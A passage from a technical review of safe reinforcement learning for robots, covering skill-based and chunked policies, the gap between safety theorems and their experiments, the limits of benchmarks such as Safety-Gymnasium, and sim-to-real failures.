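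The Ant result also shows a problem with the measure. SMBPO has the best score there because it had few violations, even though Zhang and Guo say it failed to learn a good policy. A method can also raise its score by earning more reward while falling just as often, which seems to be much of what SSkP did. According to the paper's appendix, SSkP's violation counts on Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid were comparable to those of the next-best method, excluding CPQ, which had the fewest violations but learned little. So the results are better evidence that SSkP learns efficiently than that it prevents falls.

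Zhang and Guo also tested the method with parts removed, but only on Ant and Hopper. Replacing the six-round search with a single round reduced the reward earned for a given number of violations, and removing the predictor reduced it further. Both the predictor and the search therefore contribute, at least on those two robots.

Counting violations during training is the right measure for someone who wants a robot to learn on real hardware. It doesn't give the failure rate of the finished policy, which someone deploying the robot would need. SSkP also provides no bound on violations during or after training, and Zhang and Guo did not test it on a real robot.

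The predictor's dependence on failures is harder to fix with more of the same data. A run ends at the first violation, so each fall supplies only about ten unsafe examples. If the robot makes 50 decisions a second, those examples all come from the same fifth of a second. Improving the predictor therefore requires more falls, which the method is supposed to prevent. Adversarial training has an advantage here because the opponent can produce as many simulated failures as training requires.

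### Ten actions without a correction

SSkP decodes all ten actions of a skill at once. A robot that takes 50 actions a second and moves at 2 m/s would travel 0.4 m in the 0.2 seconds before the policy chooses the next skill. If a foot slipped during the second action, the remaining eight would still be the ones chosen before the slip. If someone stepped in front of the robot just after it started a skill, it would cover that 0.4 m before it began to brake. Braking at 5 m/s² would take another 0.4 m, so the delay would double the stopping distance.

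Small surprises also add up over a block of actions. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) models this as a fixed chance per step that the planned action no longer matches what the policy would now choose. If that model is right and the chance is 1% per step, about one ten-step block in eleven contains a mismatch.

Whether a mismatch matters depends on the machine. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that imitate an expert and carry out their actions in blocks. It proves that long enough blocks keep small errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable without feedback from the policy, meaning that two slightly different motions under the same commands converge. For example, a 1 cm gap between the motions would shrink to 0.35 cm after ten steps if it shrank by 10% per step, but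 would reach 2.6 cm if it grew by 10% per step.

A robot arm that receives position commands can meet this condition because a fast low-level controller corrects its position, but a robot that has to keep its balance may not. For machines without this stability, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that in some cases no algorithm can learn from ordinary expert demonstrations alone without exponentially growing errors. They remedy this by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data also contain recoveries. SSkP learns its policy by trial and error, so the proof does not cover the whole method, but its decoder is trained to imitate demonstrations.

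Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error to one action and tracking its effect. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank. Letting the policy choose again at every step rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage, so frequent decisions help only if the policy has learned to recover.

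In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation policies benefit from long blocks of actions mainly because most policies receive only the last one or two observations, while the human demonstrator remembers more. Across four simulated and two real tasks, policies with a long enough history did best when they chose a new action at every step. The experiments measured task success, so the implication for safety is indirect.

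### Skills that respond to the robot's state

A skill can respond to the current state as it runs. In *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills*, Pertsch, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced SPiRL's decoder with a network that takes in the current state at every step and produces one action at a time. The new decoder did about as well as the old one in a maze, but completed subtasks more reliably with a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The 2020 SPiRL paper had found that giving the decoder state information could make learning worse, but that version used only the state at the start of the skill.

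Other variants give the robot more freedom within a skill. *Residual Skill Policies* (2022) adds a learned correction to each decoded action. In *NBDI* (2025), the decoder also outputs a stop signal that can end a skill early. Either could make SSkP more responsive, but its risk predictor would still score each skill only once, before the skill begins.

Another option is to plan a block of actions but carry out only the first. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) proves that this can be close to optimal under certain conditions on the training data and the randomness of the environment. The theorem concerns reward and sets no limit on safety violations.

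### Theory for whole skills

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the risk of a skill a more precise definition. They start from rules that give the probability that a single action is safe. The probability that skill o finishes safely from state s is then

P(s, o) = E[ P(s, a) × (b(s′) + (1 − b(s′)) × P(s′, o)) ]

where a is the skill's next action, s′ the state that follows, and b(s′) the probability that the skill ends there. If a skill takes ten steps and each is safe with probability 99%, the whole skill is safe with probability 90%. Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution, provided that there is a limit on how long a skill can last. A network can learn to estimate the solution from experience, but the theorem does not limit the network's error.

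The policy then chooses each skill with a probability proportional to its original preference times its estimated safety. Suppose two skills have equal preference and are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The overall probability of safety rises from 50% to 82%, but the policy still chooses the second skill 10% of the time, whereas a strict filter would never allow it. The safety estimate also only covers the time until the skill ends, so a skill that leaves the robot intact but about to fall counts as safe. The adversarial methods use a target set to prevent this mistake.

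Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where the agent had to repeat its previous action 30% of the time, a crude form of momentum. Compared with a shield that checked one action at a time, the method reduced violations during training by 75% when it learned the safety estimates at the same time, and by 98% when it learned them beforehand. This supports judging skills as a whole, since momentum makes the next action a poor guide to what follows. But the researchers wrote the skills by hand and assumed correct rules and perfect sensors.

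Two further approaches use the geometry of the surroundings or the equations of motion. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) adapts a demonstrated skill using a reward that depends on the distance to obstacles, then transfers the learned policy to a real robot. The reward discourages collisions but does not limit how often they happen. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a high-level policy to choose skills and control barrier functions to restrict the actions within each one. A poor choice of skill therefore need not cause a safety violation, though this protection depends on the quality of the barrier function.

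## Which assumptions behind the safety proofs fail in practice?

Few experiments meet all the conditions of the safety theorem that accompanies them. This is easy to check for two theorems, because Mestres et al. and Oh et al. each published experiments alongside their proofs. Some conditions fail because meeting them would take an impossible amount of computation. Others fail on any physical machine because its computer acts at intervals, its motors have limits and its sensors are noisy.

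### Safe updates to a policy

Mestres and colleagues try to keep a policy within its safety limit during training. Their method, RSGF-RL (for "robust safe gradient flow"), adjusts θ, the parameters of the policy's neural network. V₁(θ) is the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, so any policy with V₁ ≤ 0 is within the limit. For example, if the limit is a 1% chance of a violation per run, a policy with a 4% chance has V₁ = 0.03. V₀(θ) is the negative of the expected reward, so lower is better.

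Ordinary training moves θ in the direction −∇V₀, which raises the reward fastest. RSGF-RL moves it by hξ, where h is the step size and ξ is the direction that minimises

‖ξ + ∇V₀‖² subject to αV₁ + ∇V₁·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

This is the direction closest to ordinary training that still meets a safety condition. In that condition, ∇V₁·ξ is the predicted change in V₁. When a policy is well within its limit, V₁ is negative and an update may make the policy somewhat riskier, with α setting how much of the margin one update may use. At the limit, an update may not add risk, and beyond it the update must make the policy safer. The β term rules out steps so long that the prediction becomes unreliable. A control barrier function applies the same logic to motor commands.

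With exact values and small enough steps, a policy that starts within its limit stays there after every update. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate V₁ and the gradients from N simulated runs, or rollouts, per update. The theorem allows for this. If the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kp, every policy over K updates satisfies

V₁ ≤ b + ε + (√n b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh))

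Here p is the failure probability allowed per update, ε is the tolerance for random error, and n is the number of parameters. The biases b and b′ are systematic errors in the estimates of V₁ and of each component of its gradient. L limits how quickly that gradient can change. If the first policy is unsafe, the bound also includes its initial excess, which is multiplied by 1 − αh at each update and so shrinks.

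The theorem requires enough rollouts to satisfy both of these conditions:

N ≥ 2B² ln(4/p) / ε² and N ≥ 2nG² ln(4n/p) / ε²

B and G are the largest amounts that one rollout can contribute to the estimates of V₁ and of a gradient component.

### Two billion rollouts per update

Suppose that B, G, α, β and L all equal 1, the step size is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.05 and the network has 100,000 parameters. Suppose also that the allowed failure probability is 0.00001 per update, so that the bound holds over 1,000 updates with probability at least 99%. The first condition then requires 2 × 12.9 / 0.0025, or about 10,300 rollouts per update. The second requires 2 × 100,000 × 24.4 / 0.0025, or about 1.95 billion rollouts per update, which is about 620 years of simulated movement at ten seconds per rollout.

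If the estimates are unbiased, V₁ is at most 0.0525, so a policy with a 1% limit could still have a violation in up to 6.25% of its runs.

The second requirement is so large because the proof keeps the combined error of all 100,000 gradient components within 0.05, which leaves about 0.00016 for each. The proof also uses only the largest possible value of each component and does not account for how much the values vary, so it may require far more rollouts than a typical problem needs.

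For squatting and crawling, Mestres and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in parallel and updated the policy after every 24 steps, or about half a second of movement. Even if each half-second fragment counted as a full rollout, 4,096 would be less than half of the first requirement and about 1/480,000 of the second. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the true constants, but 100,000 parameters is realistic, since the squatting network has about 164,000 connections between its hidden layers alone.

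More rollouts would not remove bias. A bias of 0.001 in each gradient component would raise the bound in the example from 0.0525 to about 0.18. The experiments introduced bias by using learned critics and taking several optimisation steps per batch of data, and the researchers have no tight limits on the size of that bias.

The bound also depends heavily on α. The humanoid experiments used α = 0.00002, which would raise the bound in the example to 125. The discounted cost in these experiments can never exceed 100, so this bound would rule out nothing. The theorem also guarantees little for a policy that starts unsafe, as an untrained humanoid policy usually does. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task, it guarantees a reduction of only about 6% in the initial excess. The drone experiment used α = 0.1 and a smaller step size, which would give a much more useful bound of about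 0.065.

Another theorem in the paper links the training cost to the chance of a violation, but discounting makes the resulting limit too loose to be useful for the humanoid. The target was a violation in at most 10% of ten-second runs. During training, each step counts 1% less than the one before, so a violation at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. With these numbers, the formula gives an upper limit of about 300% on the chance of a violation.

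Besides the shortfall in rollouts, Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not meet a step-size condition and that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. For crawling, they lowered the height limit from 30 cm to 20 cm during training, although the theorem assumes a fixed limit.

### What the robots did anyway

Despite this, a simulated humanoid trained with RSGF-RL learned to walk with far fewer violations than under PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm, and earned a similar reward. A violation meant that the robot's base dropped below 67 cm, its trunk leaned too far or its centre of pressure left the area supported by its feet. In the squatting task, RSGF-RL was also safer than two established constrained methods and earned similar or higher reward.

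RSGF-RL's only advantage over PPO with a well-tuned safety penalty in the squatting task was that it didn't require a search for the right penalty weight. The evidence for RSGF-RL is stronger in the drone task, which involved reaching a series of targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which flew towards the drone. PPO gained reward by acting less safely, and larger penalties made its training unstable, whereas RSGF-RL needed little tuning.

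The policies then ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The paper does not report the number of hardware trials, so these results show that the policies can work on real machines but not how often they fail.

### Perfect filters and learned ones

The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* assumes a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and allows every safe one. Blocking every unsafe action is enough to keep training safe, but the robot may lose reward if the filter also blocks safe actions. The theorem also assumes that training starts from safe states and that the robot's behaviour doesn't change over time, which worn joints or a draining battery would violate.

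Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of benchmark tasks. In one task the car drove to a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding walls, and in the other it drove quickly around a circle inside walls. The car had 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for an exact filter, so they trained neural networks and used them in two approximate filters.

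The value-based filter compares the network's safety estimate with a threshold and has no formal guarantee. The rollout-based filter, like a gameplay filter, simulates up to 100 steps ahead and allows an action only if the simulated car slows almost to a stop without a violation. Because a stopped car is safe in these tasks, a badly trained network can make this filter too cautious but not unsafe.

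Each method had five training runs on each task, with 100,000 steps per run for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in any run, a total of 1.25 million steps. The value-based filter allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Policies trained with the filters earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

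The filter's record of zero safety failures supports the theorem's claim that the filter is safe when its simulator predicts the car's motion exactly. The car in the test was also simulated. A physical car would not follow the prediction exactly, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

The evidence for the reward claim is weaker. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more reward than the one trained with the value-based filter. Two perfect filters would allow the same best reward, so either at least one filter was too restrictive or training had not reached the best policy. The researchers also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best reward and fewest violations, a process that could cause repeated crashes on a real car.

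### Why a real robot cannot have zero violations

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) study ATACOM, a method that needs no separate filter because it redefines the policy's actions so that, in theory, every action is safe. The designer writes each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds a variable μ for the remaining margin, so that k(s) + μ = 0. The robot stays within its limits as long as it moves along the surface this equation describes.

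When a robot approaches a wall, ATACOM scales down the part of the command that points at the wall as the remaining distance, μ, shrinks. With one choice of settings, a full-speed command produces 71% of full speed at 10 cm from the wall, 10% at 1 cm and 1% at 1 mm. The policy can therefore try random actions while it learns, without needing a network to detect danger, but the designer has to supply the limits and a model of the robot's motion.

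Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by ATACOM's developers, explains why the method still cannot eliminate violations. The proof assumes that the robot adjusts its command continuously, but a digital controller holds each command for a short time. The article compares ATACOM to moving on the surface of a sphere. If the sphere has a radius of 1 m and the robot moves at 1 m/s with 50 commands a second, it travels 2 cm in a straight line on each command and ends up 0.2 mm off the surface. Those errors add up to about 1 cm every second. Doubling the command rate halves the drift. ATACOM also applies a correction that pulls the robot back, but only at intervals.

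The same problem can make a safety filter allow unsafe commands. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) simulated a simple model fitted to data from a real drone. At zero speed, a motor command had no immediate effect on the filter's measure of safety, so the filter allowed any command, which then stayed in force until the next check. The simulated drone left its safe set even with a check every millisecond. They note that many real robots nevertheless use such filters successfully, especially with short intervals between checks.

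Motor limits break another assumption, that a safe command always exists and that the robot can carry it out. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm playing air hockey under 21 limits on its joints and position. When they gave ATACOM too high a value for the arm's top speed, it issued commands that the motors could not follow, and violations increased. Too low a value generally reduced violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly. With the correct value, 0.1% of training episodes still contained a violation, mainly because the policy acted only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly.

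Sensing errors can matter much more. To avoid a moving obstacle, ATACOM needs the obstacle's speed, which a robot usually has to estimate from successive positions. Small position errors then become large speed errors. If two readings taken 10 milliseconds apart are each wrong by 1 mm in opposite directions, the estimated speed is wrong by 20 cm/s. The table below gives the share of simulated episodes in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each entry, with ten obstacles circling fixed points.

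| Top speed of obstacles, relative to the robot's | Exact speed known | Speed estimated from noisy positions | Speed ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

In the faster settings, sometimes no available command could avoid a collision, even with perfect knowledge of the obstacles' speed. ATACOM handles one step at a time, so it can let a robot move into a place where obstacles will later trap it. Robohub compares this to a pack of predators cornering an animal that could dodge any one of them.

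Liu and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem that allows for modelling errors and disturbances. If these push the robot towards a limit at no more than ω metres per second, and the correction has strength λ, the robot ends up no more than about ω/λ past the limit. An error of 5 cm/s and a correction strength of 10 per second give a violation of at most 5 mm. A designer who knows both numbers can set the controller's limit 5 mm inside the real one. This theorem also assumes continuous control.

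After initial training in simulation, a real robot arm practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. Its success rate at scoring rose from 12% to 71%. The largest violation in the regular tests stayed close to zero, even though the assumption of continuous control never held.

### How much does a broken assumption matter?

A broken assumption voids the guarantee, even if the assumption is nearly true. A team that uses 4,096 rollouts where the theorem requires 1.95 billion cannot claim even a slightly weaker version of the theorem's 99% guarantee. A poor protective component can also make a system less safe. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a fixed recovery policy that takes over when a simulated robot is in danger. When the recovery policies were not good enough, a two-legged walker fell about three times as often as it did under ordinary training with no recovery policy.

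A machine can be safe without meeting the conditions in a safety proof, because those conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The rollout requirement of Mestres and colleagues covers the worst errors their assumptions allow, and typical errors are probably much smaller. Their policies had few violations even where the theorem guaranteed almost nothing under their own settings. In those cases, the theorem's main contribution was the update rule.

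Designers can also use theory to decide what to change. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) analyses the states in which a filter stops working, combines several barrier functions to remove those states, and derives the longest interval between checks that keeps the system safe. The air hockey tests similarly support assuming a low top speed for the arm when the true value is uncertain.

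The most useful theorems for real machines are those whose assumptions an engineer can measure. Hardware tests reveal delays, tracking errors and motor limits, and a designer can add a margin for each. No comparable test establishes that a learned filter is perfect, that the bias in 100,000 gradient components is small, or that adversarial training started close enough to an equilibrium to converge. When a safety claim depends on assumptions like these, the theorem adds little to the evidence from trials.

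## Which simulated benchmarks are used, and what do they measure?

The evidence for most of these controllers comes from tests rather than proofs, and most of those tests are run in a few shared simulators. A benchmark specifies the robot, the task, the definition of an unsafe step and the scoring, so research groups can compare their methods. The usual safety score is the time a simulated robot spends breaking a rule, averaged over many runs, which does not measure how often a real robot will hit something.

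### Which benchmarks are still in use

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, offered three simulated robots (a simple vehicle called Point, a car and a four-legged walker) and three tasks: reaching goals, pushing a box and pressing buttons. By 2022 it was one of the field's most popular public benchmarks, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). But it relied on a software package that its developers stopped updating after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on the current version of the MuJoCo physics simulator and added robots, tasks and code for 16 algorithms.

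Safety-Gymnasium is now the most widely used benchmark for safe control of simulated robots, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a typical recent use, reports average reward and cost on ten of its tasks. *SHAPO* (2026) still uses two tasks from the original Safety Gym, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Safety Gym together with another older benchmark, the Real-World RL suite. CRAX is itself a new benchmark, which runs on graphics processors and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium.

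| Benchmark | What the robot does | What counts as unsafe | Usual safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Reaches goals, pushes boxes, presses buttons | Entering a hazard area or hitting certain objects | Average cost per run or per step |
| Safety-Gymnasium | The same, plus running and circling | The same, plus speeding or crossing a boundary | Average cost per run, usually with a limit of 25 |
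| CRAX | Similar tasks, plus crouching and walking with some feet raised | The same, plus rising too high or putting down the wrong foot | Average cost per run, with a limit of 25 |
| safe-control-gym | Balances a pole on a cart or flies a drone | Leaving a permitted range of positions, angles or commands | Constraint violations |
| Real-World RL suite | Balances or walks despite simulated faults | Breaking limits on, for example, joint angle or speed | Constraint violations |
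| DSRL | Learns from recordings only | Whatever the original simulator penalised | Average cost divided by the limit, where 1 or less is safe |
| MuJoCo running tasks | Runs as fast as possible | Falling, which ends the run | Total falls during training |

Two of these benchmarks include imperfect conditions. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers apply the same disturbance repeatedly to the robot's commands, sensor readings or mass. The Real-World RL suite (Dulac-Arnold and colleagues) adds delays, noisy or stuck sensors and changing physical parameters to standard control tasks.

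The running tasks have the easiest score to interpret. A run ends at the first fall, so it has at most one violation, and the average number of violations per run equals the chance of falling. Zhang and Guo evaluated their skill-based method on such tasks. *SafeExplorer*, which uses a recovery policy supplied in advance, reports 21 to 255 times fewer training falls than ordinary PPO on three simulated robots.

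### What a cost of 25 means

In PointGoal1, a task described on Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the Point robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. The software places a goal, eight hazards and one vase at random in a small arena. At each step the policy receives 48 distance readings, 16 each for the goal, the hazards and the vase, along with 12 readings of the robot's own motion. It outputs two numbers, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. The run ends after 1,000 steps.

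Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, so a cost of 25 means that the robot spent 25 steps, or 2.5% of its time, inside hazards. It could have spent all 25 steps crossing one hazard, or clipped the edges of hazards 25 times for one step each.

The cost does not measure collisions. The hazards are flat areas that the robot can drive over, and hitting the vase, the only solid object, adds nothing to the cost. In the harder version, PointGoal2, hitting any of the ten vases does add to the cost, but the total combines collisions with time spent in hazards.

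The cost limit of 25 is also much stricter in some tasks than in others. Ji and colleagues trained ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, and its average cost on PointGoal1 was 48, so a safe method only has to roughly halve the time PPO's robot spends in hazards. In a running task with a speed limit, PPO's four-legged robot exceeded that speed in 944 of 1,000 steps, so meeting the cost limit requires a 97% reduction.

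A safety score is informative only alongside the reward, because a robot can also meet any safety limit by barely moving. On the harder goal task with the four-legged walker, seven of the eight safe algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested scored exactly zero on the measure of unsafe behavior, but their rewards were below 0.1, compared with 42 for PPO.

### Training, seeds and trials

Benchmarks can count violations during training or afterwards, and a method can do well on one count and badly on the other. Tomilin and colleagues measured both for four methods. When a simulated humanoid had to run under a speed limit, all four methods finished training with their average cost within budget, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of the three, P3O, exceeded the budget of 25 by more than 25 on average over all of training.

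Vignola and colleagues set a stricter goal, that every policy used during training should stay within the limit on average.

Researchers repeat their experiments in two ways. A seed is one repetition of the whole training process with different random numbers, and it produces a new policy. An evaluation run tests a finished policy once, and is the simulated counterpart of a trial on a real machine. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten seeds per method and ran each resulting policy 1,000 times. The 10,000 runs for each method give a good estimate of how often its ten policies fail in the simulator, but a much weaker estimate of how often the next policy it produces will fail. If one training process in twenty produced a dangerous policy, ten seeds would produce no dangerous policies about 60% of the time.

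An evaluation with too few runs can miss rare failures. A policy that fails once in a hundred runs has about a 90% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

The paper with 10,000 runs also reports the share of runs with no violations and the size of the largest violation, which are more useful to an engineer than an average. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of unsafe steps separately from the share of unsafe runs. It also retests each policy with its commands delayed by one step.

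### What re-evaluations have found

The most serious published criticism is that an acceptable average can hide very bad runs. Tetteh and Fleming showed this on PointGoal1 and also tested two harder navigation tasks. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger types of constraint, including two that penalise a policy for its worst runs. On PointGoal1, the reward collapsed while the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. But on two running tasks with speed limits, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit and kept a useful reward. They suggest the tasks differ because a running robot can often be both safe and successful in the same run, whereas safe runs in the navigation tasks were rare or achieved little. A good result on a speed-limit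 task is therefore weak evidence that a controller can avoid obstacles.

A lower average cost also doesn't always mean a more robust policy. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the constrained method with the lowest average cost, 1.17, was less robust to errors in the robot's observations than a method with an average cost of 1.52. The method with the higher cost scored better on both of the paper's robustness measures, 99.6% versus 98.5% on one and 94.4% versus 91.7% on the other.

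The same algorithm can also get very different scores on the same task. The table compares PointGoal1 results from Ji and colleagues' 2023 paper and Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 paper. The two "Lag" algorithms use the automatically adjusted penalty λ, while CPO and FOCOPS restrict how each update may change the policy.

| Algorithm | Reward, 2023 | Cost, 2023 | Reward, 2026 | Cost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
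| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | 2.9 | 19 |
| TRPO-Lag | 19.0 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 47 |
| FOCOPS | 14.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 52 |
| PPO-Lag | 12.5 | 37.6 | 10.2 | 55 |

With a cost limit of 25, TRPO-Lag passes and CPO fails in the 2023 results, while the 2026 results are the reverse. The 2026 scores of TRPO-Lag and FOCOPS are close to PPO's 2023 reward of 26.3 and cost of 48, as if the safety constraint had almost no effect. The reason for these differences is unclear, since the code, settings and training length may all differ.

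Different implementations of the same algorithm can produce very different results. Ji and colleagues compared three public implementations of CPO on this task and found average costs of about 27, 50 and 51. Results can vary even more between training runs. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) lists a cost of 309 ± 389 for FOCOPS on PointGoal1, although PPO also did far worse in that paper than in the 2023 tests, so the setup was probably harder.

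Benchmark results also depend on tuning. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one general PPO setting, the limit on how far an update may move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a box-pushing task, this raised the rewards of three safe methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. A new method can therefore appear better than its competitors just because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

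Tomilin and colleagues also trained eight methods with 20 seeds each to find out how many seeds are needed for a fair comparison. With two seeds, the uncertainty in the average score (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) was about 90% of the score itself. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then fell only slowly as more were added. On two tasks, the scores from three seeds happened to be close together, which made the result look more certain than it did with 20.

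Controllers trained on recorded data have the same problem. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 for a simulated drone over three seeds, where a cost of 1 or less counts as safe. The average is within the limit, but the spread is wide enough that individual results may exceed it. With six seeds, the cost was 0.74 ± 0.67.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues. With five runs per game, comparing average scores would show an improvement more than half the time even if a change had no benefit.

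### What the simulators leave out

The standard navigation cost does not measure severity. Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, whether the robot grazes the edge slowly or crosses the middle at full speed. CRAX assigns a higher cost the further the robot enters some hazards, but depth of entry is still a poor measure of injury or damage.

Safety-Gymnasium makes sensing unrealistically easy. According to its *Objects* page, the usual distance sensor, called pseudo lidar, takes the distances of objects in range directly from the simulator rather than simulating a laser, so one object can't hide another. Each type of object has its own sensor, so the robot can't mistake a vase for a hazard. A more realistic laser is available, but the same page has a warning that it makes the tasks significantly harder. Learning from cameras is harder still. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the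 sensor readings with small images, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, not even ordinary PPO with no safety limit.

Standard Safety-Gymnasium tasks also don't simulate delayed commands or wear. The Real-World RL suite can simulate delays, and it can change physical parameters, which is the nearest equivalent to a worn joint. People are missing. Some tasks have moving obstacles, but these follow a set pattern and don't react to the robot as a person would. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully cover the safety constraints that matter when people and robots work together.

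*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested a safety filter for simulated cars. Collisions were too rare to use as the safety signal, so the filter used closeness to other vehicles instead. It reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. A measure of risky closeness also fell sharply, but so did the minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries, which would normally suggest more danger. Because these two measures conflicted, the collision rate was needed to tell whether the filter had made driving safer.

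### Why researchers still rely on them

Simulation makes it practical to run comparisons that would take too long on hardware. Tomilin and colleagues tested eight methods on the easiest level of eight tasks with ten seeds each, for a total of 640 training runs. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which also covers two harder levels, takes two weeks on a single graphics processor. *SEVI* (2026) trained a real robot to insert a USB plug and repeated the experiment three times per method, with three hours of training each time. At that rate, 640 runs would take 80 days of continuous robot time, not counting repairs.

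Simulation also makes comparisons fairer because every method can face the same hazards and disturbances, whereas a real robot's motors warm up and its joints wear between the first test and the last. Other researchers can repeat the experiment without buying the robot. The criticisms above depended on simulation, which allowed Tetteh and Fleming to run each policy 100 times and Tomilin and colleagues to use 20 seeds.

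Benchmarks are more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a policy keeps entering hazards even with perfect sensors and commands that take effect at once, there is little reason to expect better from it on a real machine. Passing shows only that the policy works under these easy conditions.

Recent papers often limit their claims accordingly. Ji and colleagues warn that the transfer of their results to complex real-world applications "may be limited". *SafeExplorer* presents its contribution as a better way to train, "not as a hardware-practicality claim". In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to install windows with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The robot succeeded in every test, but they describe the tests as informing supervision and diagnosis "without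 constituting field guarantees".

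## Why do controllers that are safe in simulation fail on the machine?

A controller can pass every simulated benchmark and still fail on a real machine, because the machine does not respond to commands exactly as the simulator did. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. It consists of many small errors that feedback can enlarge. If a robot's foot lands a centimetre from where the simulator would have put it, the next sensor readings are slightly unfamiliar, and the controller may react with a worse command. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that feedback amplifies every kind of gap in this way.

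The same simulator error can be harmless to one policy and disastrous to another. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes the gap between simulation and reality from the loss of performance it causes. Nobody can remove the gap entirely, but a policy that tolerates it can still work.

### What simulators get wrong

Friction is a common source of error for walking robots. Real materials deform, and a foot can alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators save time by treating contacts as points or springs and by using rough limits on friction. A robot sliding at 2 m/s stops in 25 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but needs 51 cm if the real floor gives only 0.4. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lowered the friction under a simulated four-legged robot after training and also changed its body density and turning strength. A policy trained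 under the original conditions then exceeded its limit on extreme joint angles.

Most simulators also let motors deliver the requested force instantly. Real motors lag, gears have slack, and a battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the available torque. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, measured the effect of lag on a simulated drone. They trained the policy as if the drone could tilt instantly, then added a second controller that took time to rotate it to the requested angle. The drone crossed its safety boundary only when this controller was both slow (a natural frequency of 5 radians per second or less) and prone to overshooting (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less). With every other setting they tried, it stayed safe from all 100 starting points.

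Delay causes trouble even if the motors are perfect. Sensors, computers, networks and motor electronics all add delay, and even a short one matters to a robot that has to balance. If a robot topples like a pendulum with its weight half a metre above the pivot, an uncorrected lean grows by about 19% in 40 milliseconds and 56% in 100. A correction that was strong enough in the simulator may then be too weak.

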